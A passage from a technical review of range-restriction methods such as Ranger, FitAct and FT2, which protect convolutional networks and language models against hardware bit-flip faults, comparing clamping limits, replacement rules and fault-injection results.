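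By contrast, *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* found practically no benefit from Ranger in int8 networks that estimate quantities such as house prices. Over the full range of fault rates, bit flips added 99% as much error to the median network with Ranger as without it. This result does not contradict Chen and colleagues, because these networks had no convolutional layers and the flips struck stored weights, often in clusters. But it weakens their untested expectation that Ranger would still work with 8-bit quantized numbers.

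### Tests closer to the hardware

An independent replication with faults in a real processor gave mixed results. For *Robust Neural Networks*, his master's thesis at the University of Coimbra, Morais (2021) wrote his own version of Ranger and flipped bits in processor registers while small networks classified test images. On handwritten digits, Ranger lowered the SDC rate in every network he tested, by as much as 69%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it raised the rate by 3% to 22%. On traffic signs and pictures of clothing, the rate fell in the larger of his two networks and rose in the smaller one. Morais writes in his abstract that Ranger consistently improved fault tolerance, but his detailed results do not support this.

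Morais suspects that his results differ from those of Chen and colleagues because he used a different programming language and library. The type of fault seems at least as likely a cause, because registers hold memory addresses and loop counters as well as activations, and a clamp cannot repair a calculation that read the wrong data. He also set tighter limits, at the 99th percentile of the recorded activations, and clamped only after ReLU layers, without extending the limits to pooling. His timings don't show how much time clamping adds, because the tests ran faster with Ranger on every dataset even though clamping only adds work.

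On GPUs, a single fault often corrupts a whole row or block of a convolution's output. Cavagnero and colleagues took such patterns from particle-beam experiments and circuit-level simulations, and they regard a single flipped bit as an unrealistically mild fault. *Improving Deep Neural Network Reliability via Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training* (Fernandes dos Santos, Cavagnero and colleagues, 2025) tested ReLU6 alone against these patterns in a 44-layer ResNet. On CIFAR-10, the injected faults lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 18.2 percentage points and the ReLU6 version's by 10.6. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many categories, the loss fell from 16.4 points to 13.6. ReLU6's cap of 6 is tighter than most of the limits that Geissler and colleagues recorded, but it prevented less than half of the accuracy loss on each dataset.

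The team then added three more measures: training the network with injected faults, moving the activation function to directly after the convolution, and filtering out NaNs. They call the result DieHardNet. Its accuracy without faults was 91.31% on CIFAR-10, slightly below the ordinary network's 92.23%.

They tested DieHardNet both by corrupting individual GPU instructions and by exposing GPUs to a neutron beam. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) explains that the beam is the harder test because it strikes the whole device, whereas injection software reaches only some of a chip's resources. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues ran two NVIDIA GPUs for 50 hours at the ChipIR facility in Britain, equivalent to about 570,000 years of natural radiation. The beam covered the processor but not the separate DRAM chips.

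| Test of DieHardNet | Reduction in wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Corrupted instructions, CIFAR-10 | 106-fold |
| Corrupted instructions, CIFAR-100 | 5.9-fold |
| Neutron beam, older Pascal GPU | 3.5-fold |
| Neutron beam, newer Ampere GPU with ECC on | 2.7-fold |
| Neutron beam, newer Ampere GPU with ECC off | 1.2-fold |

The beam tests are the most realistic of these tests, and they show a much smaller benefit than the fault injections. One probable reason is that the injected faults changed only the results of floating-point instructions, while neutrons also hit caches, registers and schedulers. A fault in a GPU's scheduler can affect 32 threads at once. The beam tests also covered only the complete DieHardNet, so they do not show how much of the benefit came from clamping.

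On the Ampere GPU, DieHardNet had a clearer advantage when ECC was on. This fits Chen and colleagues' assumption that ECC should protect stored data while clamping handles arithmetic errors. With ECC off, the NaN filter exposed more memory to neutrons because it used 16% more registers, and harmless output errors were 35% more frequent than in the ordinary network.

Whether the remaining errors are acceptable depends on how often faults occur. Cavagnero and colleagues put the natural rate at about one radiation-induced error per GPU every three to four years, or roughly 30,000 per billion hours. Chen and colleagues cite a limit of ten failures per billion hours from the car safety standard ISO 26262. If every error behaved like one of their injected faults, an unprotected classifier would give about 4,500 wrong answers per billion hours, and Ranger would reduce this to about 130. The 3.5-fold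 reduction from the Pascal beam test would leave more than 1,200. These estimates are rough because the two teams count errors differently, but both are well above the limit, so a car would need other protection alongside the clamps.

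## Where should the limits be set, and what should replace an out-of-range value?

Range restriction requires a limit and a value to replace anything outside it. A lower limit catches more faults but can also alter fault-free activations, and the replacement value determines the size of the remaining error. Ranger sets the limit at the highest activation seen during profiling and replaces outliers with that value. Other methods use different limits or replacement values, partly because many of them target bit flips in stored weights, which Ranger's designers left to ECC.

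### The observed maximum, or a little less

Chen and colleagues tried lowering the limits on the retrained Dave model, which outputs its steering angle in degrees. They set the limits at the 99.9th percentile of the recorded activations, which only one in a thousand exceeds, instead of at the maximum. The share of faults that moved the steering by more than 120 degrees fell from 2.23% to 0.27%. The gain was smaller when averaged over all four tolerances. The SDC rate was then 2.9% with the lowered limits and, based on the team's published averages, about 4.5% with the maximum.

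The lower limits also made the model steer worse when no fault had occurred:

| Limit | Average steering error (degrees) | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| Observed maximum | 2.651 | 6.069 |
| 99.9th percentile | 2.883 | 8.572 |
| 99th percentile | 4.077 | 12.370 |
| 98th percentile | 4.884 | 13.940 |

The root mean square error gives extra weight to large errors. At the 99.9th percentile it rose by 41%, while the average error rose by only 9%, so most of the added error probably came from a few frames.

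Setting the limit at the 99.9th percentile cuts about 50 healthy values per frame on average in a layer with 50,000 activations. Chen and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal, but it affects the car all the time, while the lower limit helps only when a fault occurs. With one fault per million frames, the lower limit would prevent one steering error of more than 120 degrees about every 51 million frames. That makes it a poor choice unless the hardware fails often, which is the case Chen and colleagues had in mind.

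### Choosing a limit by injecting faults

Profiling shows which values are normal, but not which limit gives the best accuracy under faults. *FT-ClipAct* (Hoang, Hanif and Shafique, 2019) searches for that limit by injecting faults into the stored weights, measuring accuracy on a small set of validation images, and adjusting each layer's limit accordingly. It sets any activation above the limit to zero.

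The method stores only one number per layer, but the search requires many fault injections before deployment. It made AlexNet and VGG-16 more resistant to faults, but the tests used persistent faults in weight memory, so the result cannot be compared directly with Ranger's SDC rates.

### Separate limits for each neuron

If a layer has a single limit, it must be at least as high as the largest normal activation of any neuron in that layer. If one neuron normally reaches 100 and another never exceeds 3, both get a limit of 100, and a fault can raise the second neuron to more than 30 times its normal maximum without exceeding the limit. In *FitAct*, Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues (2021) measured the maximum activation of every neuron in the second layer of VGG16 and found that these maximums varied widely. When they lowered the shared limit, accuracy under faults improved at first, but lowering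 it too far reduced accuracy even without faults.

FitAct therefore gives each neuron its own limit, λ, and learns it by gradient descent, the usual way of training a network. An abrupt drop to zero at the limit would give the training method no usable slope there, so FitAct uses a smooth version:

f(x) = max(0, x − x / (1 + e^(k(λ − x))))

The constant k sets how steep the drop is. (The published formula swaps λ and x in the exponent, which gives the intended curve only if k is negative.) With λ = 10 and k = 5, an input of 8 stays almost exactly 8 and an input of 12 becomes almost zero. An input of 10 becomes 5, so the smooth curve reduces healthy values very close to the limit.

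The developer first trains the network normally, then freezes its weights and starts each λ at the neuron's highest activation on the training data. A second, shorter round of training minimizes

ordinary loss + (ζ / N) × (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_N²)

Here N is the number of neurons and ζ sets how strongly the training favours low limits. The second term pushes every limit down, while the ordinary loss counteracts this when a lower limit would cause mistakes. The developer decides how much accuracy to give up. This round of training took 21 minutes for ResNet50, 4 for VGG16 and 1 for AlexNet, or about 6% to 7% of the original training time, and required no fault injection.

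Ghavami and colleagues tested FitAct by flipping random bits in 32-bit fixed-point parameters, including the limits themselves. At a fault rate of 3 in a million, results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Network | Accuracy without faults | FitAct under faults | FT-ClipAct under faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 95.03% | 84.81% | 52.47% |
| VGG16 | 93.57% | 90.28% | 61.63% |

Ranger gave almost no protection at this rate. But if the rate applies to each stored bit, a network with 15 million parameters would have about 1,400 flipped bits at once, all in memory that Ranger's designers assumed ECC would protect. The test shows that Ranger is a poor substitute for ECC, but it is weak evidence of how well Ranger handles a single transient fault in a calculation.

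FitAct's limits are both finer and learned, so the comparison also does not show how well a learned limit for each layer, or a limit for each channel, would have worked. A channel is the grid of activations that one block of weights produces as it moves across the image.

### The memory cost of finer limits

The second convolutional layer of VGG16, which Ghavami and colleagues examined, has 64 channels. On CIFAR-10's images of 32 × 32 pixels, each channel contains 1,024 activations. On ImageNet's usual 224 × 224 pixels, it contains 50,176. If each upper limit takes four bytes, the layer needs:

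| Stored numbers | 32 × 32 images | 224 × 224 images |
|---|---|---|
| One limit for the layer | 4 bytes | 4 bytes |
| One limit per channel | 256 bytes | 256 bytes |
| One limit per neuron | 262 kilobytes | 12.8 megabytes |
| The layer's own weights and biases | 148 kilobytes | 148 kilobytes |

For the larger images, the per-neuron limits need 87 times as much memory as the weights they accompany. Across all of VGG16 they would need about 54 megabytes, a tenth of the network's size. Ghavami and colleagues measured lower memory overheads, of 0.6% to 5.4%, because they used CIFAR's small images. Inference took 4.5% to 11.1% longer, compared with about 2.4% for Ranger in its GPU tests, though the two teams used different hardware and software.

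Per-neuron limits take the most memory in the early layers. In VGG16 for ImageNet, the first two layers would hold almost half of all the limits, while the last three convolutional layers would need only 1.2 megabytes in total. A designer could use per-neuron limits in the later layers and shared limits in the earlier ones, which would take a small fraction of the memory needed for per-neuron limits throughout.

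Per-channel limits seem well suited to convolutional layers. All the activations in a channel come from the same weights, so differences between their maxima partly reflect where objects tend to appear in the training images. A per-neuron limit learned from centred objects might treat a healthy activation as out of range when an object is near the edge. Per-channel limits avoid this problem and need almost no memory. A later section examines how they perform under attack.

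More limits also mean more values that faults can corrupt. A bit flip that raises a limit removes that neuron's protection, and one that lowers it can silence the neuron on every later input. Ghavami and colleagues included such flips in their tests, so FitAct's results reflect this risk.

### Clamping against zeroing

An outlier can be clamped to the limit, which keeps a strong signal, or replaced with zero, which removes it. If the correct activation was v and the limit is T, clamping leaves an error of T − v and zeroing leaves an error of v, so zeroing is more accurate when v is less than half of T. With a limit of 100 and a correct value of 2, for example, clamping leaves an error of 98 and zeroing an error of 2. Activations after ReLU are often zero or small compared with the layer's maximum, which favours zeroing when a fault caused the outlier.

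Clamping is much better than zeroing when no fault caused the out-of-range value. If the limit is 100, clamping a correct activation of 101 introduces an error of 1, while zeroing it introduces an error of 101. The better choice depends on how often correct values cross the limit.

Chen and colleagues tried replacing out-of-range values with zero on VGG16 and rejected the method because three of five inputs gave wrong results. They said the reduction was too drastic and that zeros could spread through later multiplications. Five inputs are too few to estimate an error rate, since three failures in a random sample of five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

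The inputs may also have been unusual. In five of the 50,000 validation cases, fault-free activations exceeded VGG16's limits. Chen and colleagues do not say whether these were the same five inputs, but they describe the damage as a loss of accuracy in the original model, which would be consistent with their being the same. If so, zeroing made at most three of the 50,000 answers wrong, lowering accuracy by at most 0.006 percentage points.

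Geissler and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, testing five replacement rules on three classifiers. They used 500 sets of weight faults, each applied to 1,000 images, and 100,000 separate sets of activation faults. They set the limits so that no healthy activation crossed them in the test, which removed the main risk of zeroing.

| Replacement for an outlier | Faults in weights | Faults in activations |
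|---|---|---|
| The limit, as in Ranger | Much weaker than zeroing, especially in VGG-16 and AlexNet | Very effective, except in AlexNet |
| Zero | SDC rate of about 1% or less | SDC rate below 0.5% |
| An estimate of the value before the flip | About 1% or less | Below 0.5% |
| The average of the healthy channels | About 1% or less | Weaker when there are many faults |
| A rescaled value | Better than the limit, worse than the others | Weakest |

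Without protection, ten weight faults led to an SDC rate of at least 50%. In the team's traffic-camera test, the most common dangerous mistake caused by weight faults was labelling a pedestrian as a car. Zeroing out-of-range values prevented more than 99% of these mistakes.

Range restriction was less effective at preventing runs that ended in infinities or NaNs. With ten weight faults, it reduced the share of such runs from 15% to 0.2% in ResNet-50 but left it at about 22% in VGG-16 and 26% in AlexNet.

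### Why weight faults favour zero

A transient fault in an activation usually creates one outlier at first, whereas a corrupted weight can push most of a channel out of range. Suppose the limit is 100, the correct activations are about 2, and the next layer applies a 3 × 3 block of weights, each equal to 0.1. If one activation exceeds the limit, clamping makes the next layer's sum 9.8 too high, while zeroing makes it 0.2 too low. If all nine exceed it, clamping makes the sum 88 too high, while zeroing makes it 1.8 too low.

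Clamped errors add up because the clamped values are all too high. *From Arithmetic to Logic* derives the general rule for errors in weights. Errors with random directions partly cancel, so their expected squared effect on a sum grows in proportion to the number of inputs, whereas the squared effect of errors that share a direction grows with the square of that number. The same rule applies to a channel full of clamped activations. Zeroed activations also share a direction, since they are all too low, but each error is usually small.

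Zeroing a whole channel resembles pruning, in which developers remove parts of a trained network to save computation. Networks often tolerate the loss of one channel because other channels respond to similar features.

These results largely resolve the conflict between Ranger and FT-ClipAct. FT-ClipAct deals with corrupted weights, where zeroing has a large advantage. Ranger deals with faults in calculations, where both rules usually work well, though zeroing did somewhat better in Geissler and colleagues' tests. Ghavami and colleagues also found that FT-ClipAct outperformed Ranger against bit flips in parameters. They attribute this to the large positive value that Ranger leaves in the network.

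Zeroing needs more cautious limits, however. A designer who lowers the limit to the 99.9th percentile and zeroes everything above it will delete the strongest healthy responses, which may be the ones that identify the object. FT-ClipAct and FitAct reduce this risk by checking accuracy while choosing the limits, but these tests took their profiling and test images from the same datasets. A camera's first images of snow or glare might produce more healthy outliers, and clamping would then do less harm than zeroing.

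### More elaborate replacements

The rule that Geissler and colleagues call Backflip uses the size of the outlier to estimate the value before the flip. In 32-bit floating point, only a flip in the top exponent bit can produce an outlier more than 2^64 times the limit. That bit is 0 only in numbers below 2, so the correct activation was small and Backflip returns zero. For outliers between twice the limit and 2^64 times the limit it returns 2, and for smaller outliers it returns the limit.

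Backflip performed about as well as plain zeroing but needs more comparisons. Its thresholds also make sense only for floating-point numbers.

Rescaling shrinks a channel's outliers in proportion, so that the largest becomes the limit and smaller ones fall below it. This preserves some of the pattern when a whole channel is too strong. If a channel has only one outlier, rescaling sets it to the limit, as clamping does. When one channel is corrupted, the average of the healthy channels is a plausible substitute, but this method requires some channels to be healthy.

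Chen and colleagues also tried replacing outliers with a random number between zero and the limit. In a test with 1,000 faults, some of the wrong labels changed but overall accuracy stayed the same. They considered the method workable but preferred clamping for safety-critical systems, because clamping always gives the same result for the same fault.

The simplest rules need the least computation. In PyTorch, Geissler and colleagues needed one operation for clamping but three for zeroing, two to find the values above and below the range and one to replace them. They ranked rescaling as the most computationally demanding. A fused implementation could make zeroing nearly as fast as clamping, since both need only comparisons and a replacement.

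### Activation functions with a built-in limit

An activation function that cannot return large values also sets limits, without any profiling. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) proposed this as a defence against single bit flips in stored parameters. They counted a parameter as vulnerable if flipping one of its bits could reduce the network's accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value. For the two larger networks, they estimated the share that were vulnerable from a sample of 20,000 parameters.

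| Network | Activation function | Accuracy without faults | Vulnerable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | ReLU | 98.13% | 50.2% |
| Small digit classifier | Tanh, trained from the start | 97.25% | 2.3% |
| Small digit classifier | ReLU6, trained from the start | 98.16% | 1.4% |
| AlexNet | ReLU | 56.52% | 47.3% |
| AlexNet | ReLU6, swapped in after training | 39.80% | 2.8% |
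| AlexNet | ReLU capped at each layer's maximum | 56.52% | 5.3% |
| VGG16 | ReLU | 64.28% | 41.1% |
| VGG16 | ReLU6, swapped in after training | 38.58% | 11.7% |
| VGG16 | ReLU capped at each layer's maximum | 64.28% | 12.1% |

Switching trained networks to ReLU6 lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points in AlexNet and 26 in VGG16. Capping each layer's values at that layer's own maximum, much as Ranger later did, kept the original accuracy and most of the protection. In VGG16, ReLU6's stricter cap of 6 reduced the share of vulnerable parameters only slightly more.

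Training with the bounded function from the start avoids most of the loss, as the digit classifier shows. Cavagnero and colleagues trained with ReLU6 from the start because the network then learns to rely less on values above 6. Tanh also requires training a new network, and Hong and colleagues tested it only on the digit classifier.

For very large errors in parameters, *From Arithmetic to Logic* ranks the S-shaped functions tanh and sigmoid above ReLU. Step-like functions rank higher still, because an error disappears completely unless it pushes the input across the step. The ranking covers only errors that enter the function, and an error that arises after it can pass on at full size.

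Chen and colleagues compared the tanh replacement with Ranger on five of their eight networks, using transient faults in calculations. They report that the replacement did not reduce the SDC rate in models that used tanh, because faults could occur after the function. For example, if tanh returns 0.5, a fault in the following pooling step could turn it into 1,024.5. The next convolution would spread this error over many units, and the next tanh would push most of them to 1 or −1, the strongest signals it can produce. Ranger extends the limits of −1 and 1 to the pooling step, so the faulty value becomes 1 before it spreads.

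That explanation is sound but may not account for the whole result. If those networks already used tanh, the replacement changed nothing and could not have reduced the SDC rate, regardless of where the faults occurred. Replacing ReLU with tanh helped in models that used ReLU. Chen and colleagues put the overall coverage of tanh replacement at 31.54%, compared with 97.05% for Ranger.

The comparison may also overstate Ranger's advantage over tanh on the steering models. For steering errors above 120 degrees, Chen and colleagues report SDC rates of 4.76% to 9.48% with tanh and 0% to 0.27% with Ranger. But with limits at the observed maximum, Ranger's rate was 4.01% for the original Dave model and 2.23% for the retrained one. The 0.27% figure matches the retrained model's rate with limits at the 99.9th percentile, the setting that made its steering less accurate when no fault occurred.

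## Does range restriction work for transformers and large language models?

Range restriction can work well in language models, but the clamps have to go on different layers. In a test on seven language models, Ranger's clamps, which follow only the activation layers, failed to prevent most wrong answers. Clamping selected linear layers instead prevented about 93% of them.

A transformer, the design behind language models and many newer image models, divides its input into tokens, such as short pieces of text, and represents each token as a long list of numbers called a vector. The vectors pass through many similar blocks, each with two parts. The first part, attention, mixes information between tokens. The second, a small network of two or three layers, processes each token separately. Most of the arithmetic takes place in linear layers, which multiply a vector by a large grid of weights.

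### How an error spreads

In attention, linear layers turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The model compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens, converts the results into shares that add up to one, and uses these shares to average the values. A corrupted number in one token's value therefore spreads to every token whose average includes that value, which in a language model can include all the later tokens. In a convolutional network with 3 × 3 blocks of weights, a corrupted activation reaches only nine positions in the next layer.

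Residual connections then preserve the error. Each part of a block adds its output to its input, so a huge number in this running total stays there unless a later layer cancels it. ResNet-50 also has residual connections, so they alone do not make transformers different.

Normalization is a clearer difference. ResNet-50's batch normalization uses fixed numbers at inference, whereas a transformer rescales each token's vector according to the vector's own size. Suppose a vector has 4,096 numbers of about 1 and a fault raises one of them to 1,000,000. A common form of normalization then divides the whole vector by about 15,600. The faulty number becomes 64 and all the others shrink to about 0.00006, so the token's original information is almost gone. (Attackers can also target the normalization weights, which the next section covers.)

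Language models also keep some activations for longer than one step, because they generate one token at a time and store the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. A transient fault that corrupts a key or value can therefore affect every later token in the same answer, even though the weights remain intact. Each generated token also becomes part of the model's input, so one wrong token can change the rest of the answer.

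Ko and colleagues suggest that attention, residual connections and normalization probably make language models fragile, but they did not test them separately. Many errors, however, weaken as they pass through later layers. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped single bits in three language models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters. When the fault hit one of the first 29 blocks of Phi-3.5-mini, the model still answered 81% to 82% of the questions in a science test correctly, compared with 85.2% without faults. For the last three blocks, which have few layers after them to weaken the error, the figure was just over 80%.

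The type of linear layer mattered more. The down projection, which compresses a token's vector back to its usual length, was the most fragile layer in the last block. Faults there cut the accuracy of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no questions from 82.1% to 72.1%. The layer that expands the vector was the most resilient. Huang and colleagues suggest that errors are diluted when the vector expands and concentrated when it is compressed.

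### Are language models more fragile?

Ko and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B alongside ResNet-50, flipping random bits in weights and activations and running 100 trials per error rate. They scored the language models on ARC-Easy, a science quiz with four choices per question, where guessing gives 25%. ResNet-50 held up to a bit error rate of 10^(−9), but Llama-3.1-8B lost accuracy at 10^(−10), and at 10^(−9) its accuracy fell to the level of guessing in every trial.

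The team also flipped bits in only one position at a time in Llama-3.2-1B, and nearly all the harm came from exponent bits. Flips in sign and mantissa bits had little effect until the error rate reached 10^(−5), whereas exponent flips caused failures at 10^(−12). With an average of 1.5 flips in the top exponent bit per trial, the model performed close to guessing level in 10 of 100 trials.

These results do not show that a language model is more fragile per flip, because a larger model has more bits to hit. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights and Llama-3.1-8B about 8 billion. Counting only flips in the weights gives:

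| | ResNet-50 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate at which accuracy starts to suffer | 10^(−8) | 10^(−10) |
| Flipped weight bits at that rate | about 4 | about 13 |
| Error rate at which most or all trials fail | 10^(−7) | 10^(−9) |
| Flipped weight bits at that rate | about 40 | about 130 |

On this count, the language model tolerates at least as many flips as ResNet-50. The count is rough because it leaves out activations, and the published results do not separate the two kinds of fault. The rate per bit still matters to an operator, since a model that fills more memory will suffer more faults.

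Tests with one flip per run also show little difference in resilience between transformers and convolutional networks. In *FT2*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that a random flip in a 16-bit activation gave a wrong answer in about 0.9% to 3% of runs, depending on the language model and task. The figure for Geissler and colleagues' convolutional classifiers was 1.3% to 1.6%, but those classifiers used 32-bit numbers, in which a random flip hits the top exponent bit half as often as in 16-bit numbers. In *Global Clipper*, Sved, Paulitsch and colleagues (2024) found two transformer-based object detectors more resilient than two convolutional ones.

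The number format makes a large difference to resilience. Huang and colleagues rank quantized integers as the most resilient, followed by float16, 32-bit floating point and bfloat16. Float16 has five exponent bits and bfloat16 has eight, so a flip in the top exponent bit multiplies a small number by 65,536 in float16 and by about 10^38 in bfloat16. Most tests of clamping in language models used float16, but Ko and colleagues used the more fragile bfloat16.

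### Large values in healthy models

A clamp works best when activations without faults stay in a narrow range, but language models regularly produce a few very large ones. Sun and colleagues recorded the fault-free outputs of a down projection in Vicuna-7B, a chat model. Most were close to zero, but a few were in the thousands.

A single limit for the whole layer has to be high enough for those few values, so large errors in the others can stay below it. Suppose the limit is 4,000 and a fault flips the top exponent bit of a float16 activation of 0.01. The activation becomes about 655, which is within the limit, so the clamp leaves it unchanged.

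Large activations also magnify errors in weights. A layer multiplies each weight by an activation, so any error in the weight is multiplied too. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) measured activations in OPT-125M, a small language model. One channel (a single position in the activation vector) reached about 6, while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The same weight error can therefore cause an output error about 30 times as large when multiplied by that channel's activation instead of a neighbour's.

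Liu and Chen also flipped random bits in the model's int8 weights at a rate of 3 per 10,000 bits, or roughly 200,000 flips per trial. Only 26 of 500 trials ended in severe failure, defined as a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) above 100. They traced some of these failures to single flips, all in weights that multiply the large channel. Int8 weights are very tolerant of random flips, but in a few positions a single flip can cause severe failure.

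Large activations tend to recur in the same channels, so a separate limit for each channel would fit them better than one limit for the whole layer. Liu and Chen's defence rotates the activation vector, which spreads a large value over many channels. It also adjusts the weights so that the layer's output stays the same before rounding. A value of 6 would become about 0.2 in each channel if it were spread evenly over 768 channels. Liu and Chen designed the defence to protect weights, but it might also allow tighter limits on activations.

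### Clamping inside attention

Ranger's usual clamps don't protect the linear layers in attention blocks because no ReLU follows them. Attention does use softmax to compute its weights, but Sved and colleagues report that clamping softmax harms accuracy. Their method, Global Clipper, also covers the four linear layers of each attention block. It sets its limits from 20% of the training data, as Ranger does, and replaces out-of-range values, infinities and NaNs with zero.

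A team mostly from Intel, including Ranger's co-inventor Karthik Pattabiraman, tested Global Clipper on the object detectors DINO-DETR and Lite-DETR. They flipped one sign or exponent bit at a time in 32-bit floating-point numbers. Some flips made the detectors report objects that were not there, and others made them miss real ones. In DINO-DETR, Global Clipper reduced the share of runs with faulty detections to nearly zero for faults in activations and to less than about 3% for faults in weights.

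Zeroing worked less well in Lite-DETR, which uses a different form of attention. The team then kept zeroing out-of-range values after the activation layers but clamped those in the linear layers to the layers' limits. This cut faulty detections caused by activation faults from 4.5% to 0.5%. The better replacement value can therefore differ even between closely related transformers.

Protecting only the value and output projections worked about as well as protecting all four linear layers. Sved and colleagues expect little overhead if developers fuse the clamps with neighbouring operations, but they give no timings. *FT-Transformer* (2025) also protects attention. It uses checksums for the matrix multiplications and range restriction for selected values, all in a single GPU program.

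### Taking the limits from the first token

Profiling a language model in advance can be slow or impossible. Sun and colleagues needed up to 217.5 hours on an NVIDIA A100 GPU to run 20% of a training dataset through a model, compared with about an hour for Ranger's largest network. Developers also often lack suitable data. When the team set limits using other datasets, the share of correct answers fell by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points even without faults, but they used only 50 questions, too few to measure such a small loss precisely.

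Their method, FT2, sets the limits anew for each answer:

1. Before deployment, the developer selects the linear layers whose output reaches the next linear layer without first passing through an activation function or a scaling step.
2. While the model generates its first token, the program records the smallest and largest output of each selected layer and doubles these limits.
3. For every later token, the program clamps outputs to these limits and replaces NaNs with zero.

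Step 1 leaves out the query and key projections, since attention scales down the result of comparing them. It also leaves out layers directly before an activation function. Faults in these layers produce NaNs more often because more of their outputs lie between 1 and 2, where a flip in the top exponent bit usually gives NaN. Replacing a NaN with zero does little harm because the residual connection still carries the block's input forward. Huge finite values are more dangerous, so FT2 clamps them straight after the layer that produced them.

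Sun and colleagues compared FT2 with their own versions of Ranger, Global Clipper and MaxiMals, a clamping method for vision transformers. They used seven language models with 1.5 to 7.6 billion parameters, two sets of general questions and one of maths problems. Each run had one random flip, two random flips or one exponent flip. Like Ranger's designers, the team considered only transient faults in computation and assumed that ECC protects memory. The table shows which of the layers selected in step 1 each method protects, and the resulting SDC rate:

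| Linear layer | Ranger | Global Clipper | MaxiMals | FT2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value projection | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attention output | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Up projection, in newer models | No | No | No | Yes |
| Down projection | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Average SDC rate | 2.83% | 2.61% | 0.81% | 0.25% |

The 92.92% reduction that the team reports for FT2 implies an average rate of roughly 3.5% without protection. Limits from offline profiling lowered FT2's rate only slightly further, to 0.20%, so the choice of layers mattered much more than the source of the limits. The down projection result also agrees with Huang and colleagues, who found that layer the most fragile. The two teams disagree about the up projection, which is part of the expanding step that Huang and colleagues found most resilient.

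The comparison puts the older methods at a disadvantage because they were designed for image models. The team also had to rebuild Global Clipper and MaxiMals without access to their code. Even so, Ranger's poor result is plausible, since Ranger clamps none of the linear layers where the faults occurred.

FT2 clamps to the limit instead of zeroing because healthy values may exceed limits based on a single token. Doubling the limits reduces this risk. In a test on Qwen2-7B, clamping with the original limits led to more wrong answers than no protection, while widening them by a quarter avoided most of the harm. With doubled limits, clamping healthy values seems to have done little damage. Each model was tested on 50 questions per dataset that it answered correctly without faults, with 500 fault injections per question. If clamping alone had made even one answer wrong, the SDC rate would have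 been at least 2%.

However, the answers were at most 180 tokens long. A model that writes thousands of tokens may switch to topics, languages or program code that produce larger activations than its first token did.

FT2 increased running time by 3.42% on average and by 8.91% at most. Answers that normally took 1.35 to 6.4 seconds took 32.5 to 127.5 milliseconds longer. To limit the slowdown, FT2 fuses clamping and NaN replacement into one operation, which required changing fewer than 20 lines of C++. Storing the limits takes at most 512 bytes.

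### The unprotected first token

FT2 has no limits while the model generates the first token, so at that stage it can only replace NaNs. Sun and colleagues consider this acceptable because generating the first token took less than 9% of the running time, so few faults would occur then. When they injected faults only at this stage in OPT-6.7B and replaced NaNs, at most about 0.4% of the answers were wrong. The first token is often an unimportant word such as "the".

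Huang and colleagues found this stage much more sensitive. On yes-or-no questions, where the first token was the answer, a computation fault during that token cut average accuracy from 83.7% to 79.5%, while faults during later tokens made no difference. On a programming test, accuracy fell from 42.4% to 38.5% with faults during the first token, but only to 42.0% with faults during later ones.

The difference probably comes from the tasks and from NaN replacement, which Huang and colleagues did not use in these tests. FT2 suits services that generate long answers better than those that return a single label or score, which run entirely in the stage without limits. Such services could use limits from offline profiling instead.

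Another remedy is to generate the first token twice and compare the results. Huang and colleagues report that this detected 82.2% of the harmful faults in the early stages and increased the wait for the first token by 3.37%. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the KV cache, so both attempts used the same wrong data and could produce the same wrong token.

Using int8 arithmetic in Phi's down projections also restricts the range, because an int8 number cannot hold a huge value. This raised accuracy on the science test with a fault during the first token from 81.8% to 83.0%, but lowered accuracy without faults from 85.2% to 84.4%. Since hardware faults are rare, the loss outweighs the gain unless the developer wants int8 for its speed.

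### Protecting the range of each stored value

RangeGuard uses ranges to repair memory errors. It labels each value in memory with the numeric interval the value belongs to, and the hardware protects this label rather than every bit of the value. Ko and colleagues chose this approach because faults in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can damage up to 32 neighbouring bits at once. GPU memory typically has only 16 spare bits for each block of 256 data bits, too few to restore that many bits exactly.

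A block of eight 32-bit values might have 0.3 as its second value, in an interval represented by 0.25, and 5 as its eighth, in an interval represented by 4.

1. When the GPU writes the block, the memory controller assigns each value to one of 16 intervals. This gives eight labels of four bits each.
2. An error-correcting code computes four 4-bit check symbols from the labels. The controller stores these 16 bits with the unchanged data and discards the labels.
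3. A fault scrambles all 32 bits of the second and eighth values, which become, for example, 10^30 and 10^(−12).
4. When the GPU reads the block, the controller computes the labels again from the damaged data. Two of them are now wrong.
5. The decoder uses the check symbols to find the two wrong labels and restore the right ones.
6. The controller replaces the damaged values with 0.25 and 4. The other six values pass through unchanged.

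The code is a Reed–Solomon code, which can correct half as many symbols as it has check symbols, so two here. If a third value falls outside its interval, the controller usually reports an uncorrectable error. A flip that keeps a value within its interval goes uncorrected but uses none of the code's capacity.

Ranger would have reduced 10^30 only to the limit for the whole layer. RangeGuard has information about each value, so it returns a number close to 0.3 even in a layer whose normal activations reach the thousands. It can also correct an error that moves a value into another interval but keeps it within the layer's limits.

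Ko and colleagues tested two versions for bfloat16. One has 16 intervals and can repair one damaged 32-bit region per block, while the other has four intervals and can repair two. In an example with four intervals, all magnitudes below 2 share the representative value 0.5. The 16-interval version worked better for ResNet-50 and Llama-3.2-1B, and the four-interval version worked better for Llama-3.1-8B.

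The team then injected a mixture of single flips and larger clusters into weights and activations, again with 100 trials per rate:

| Model | Sharp loss of accuracy without protection | Near-normal accuracy with RangeGuard |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | around 10^(−8) | up to 10^(−7) |
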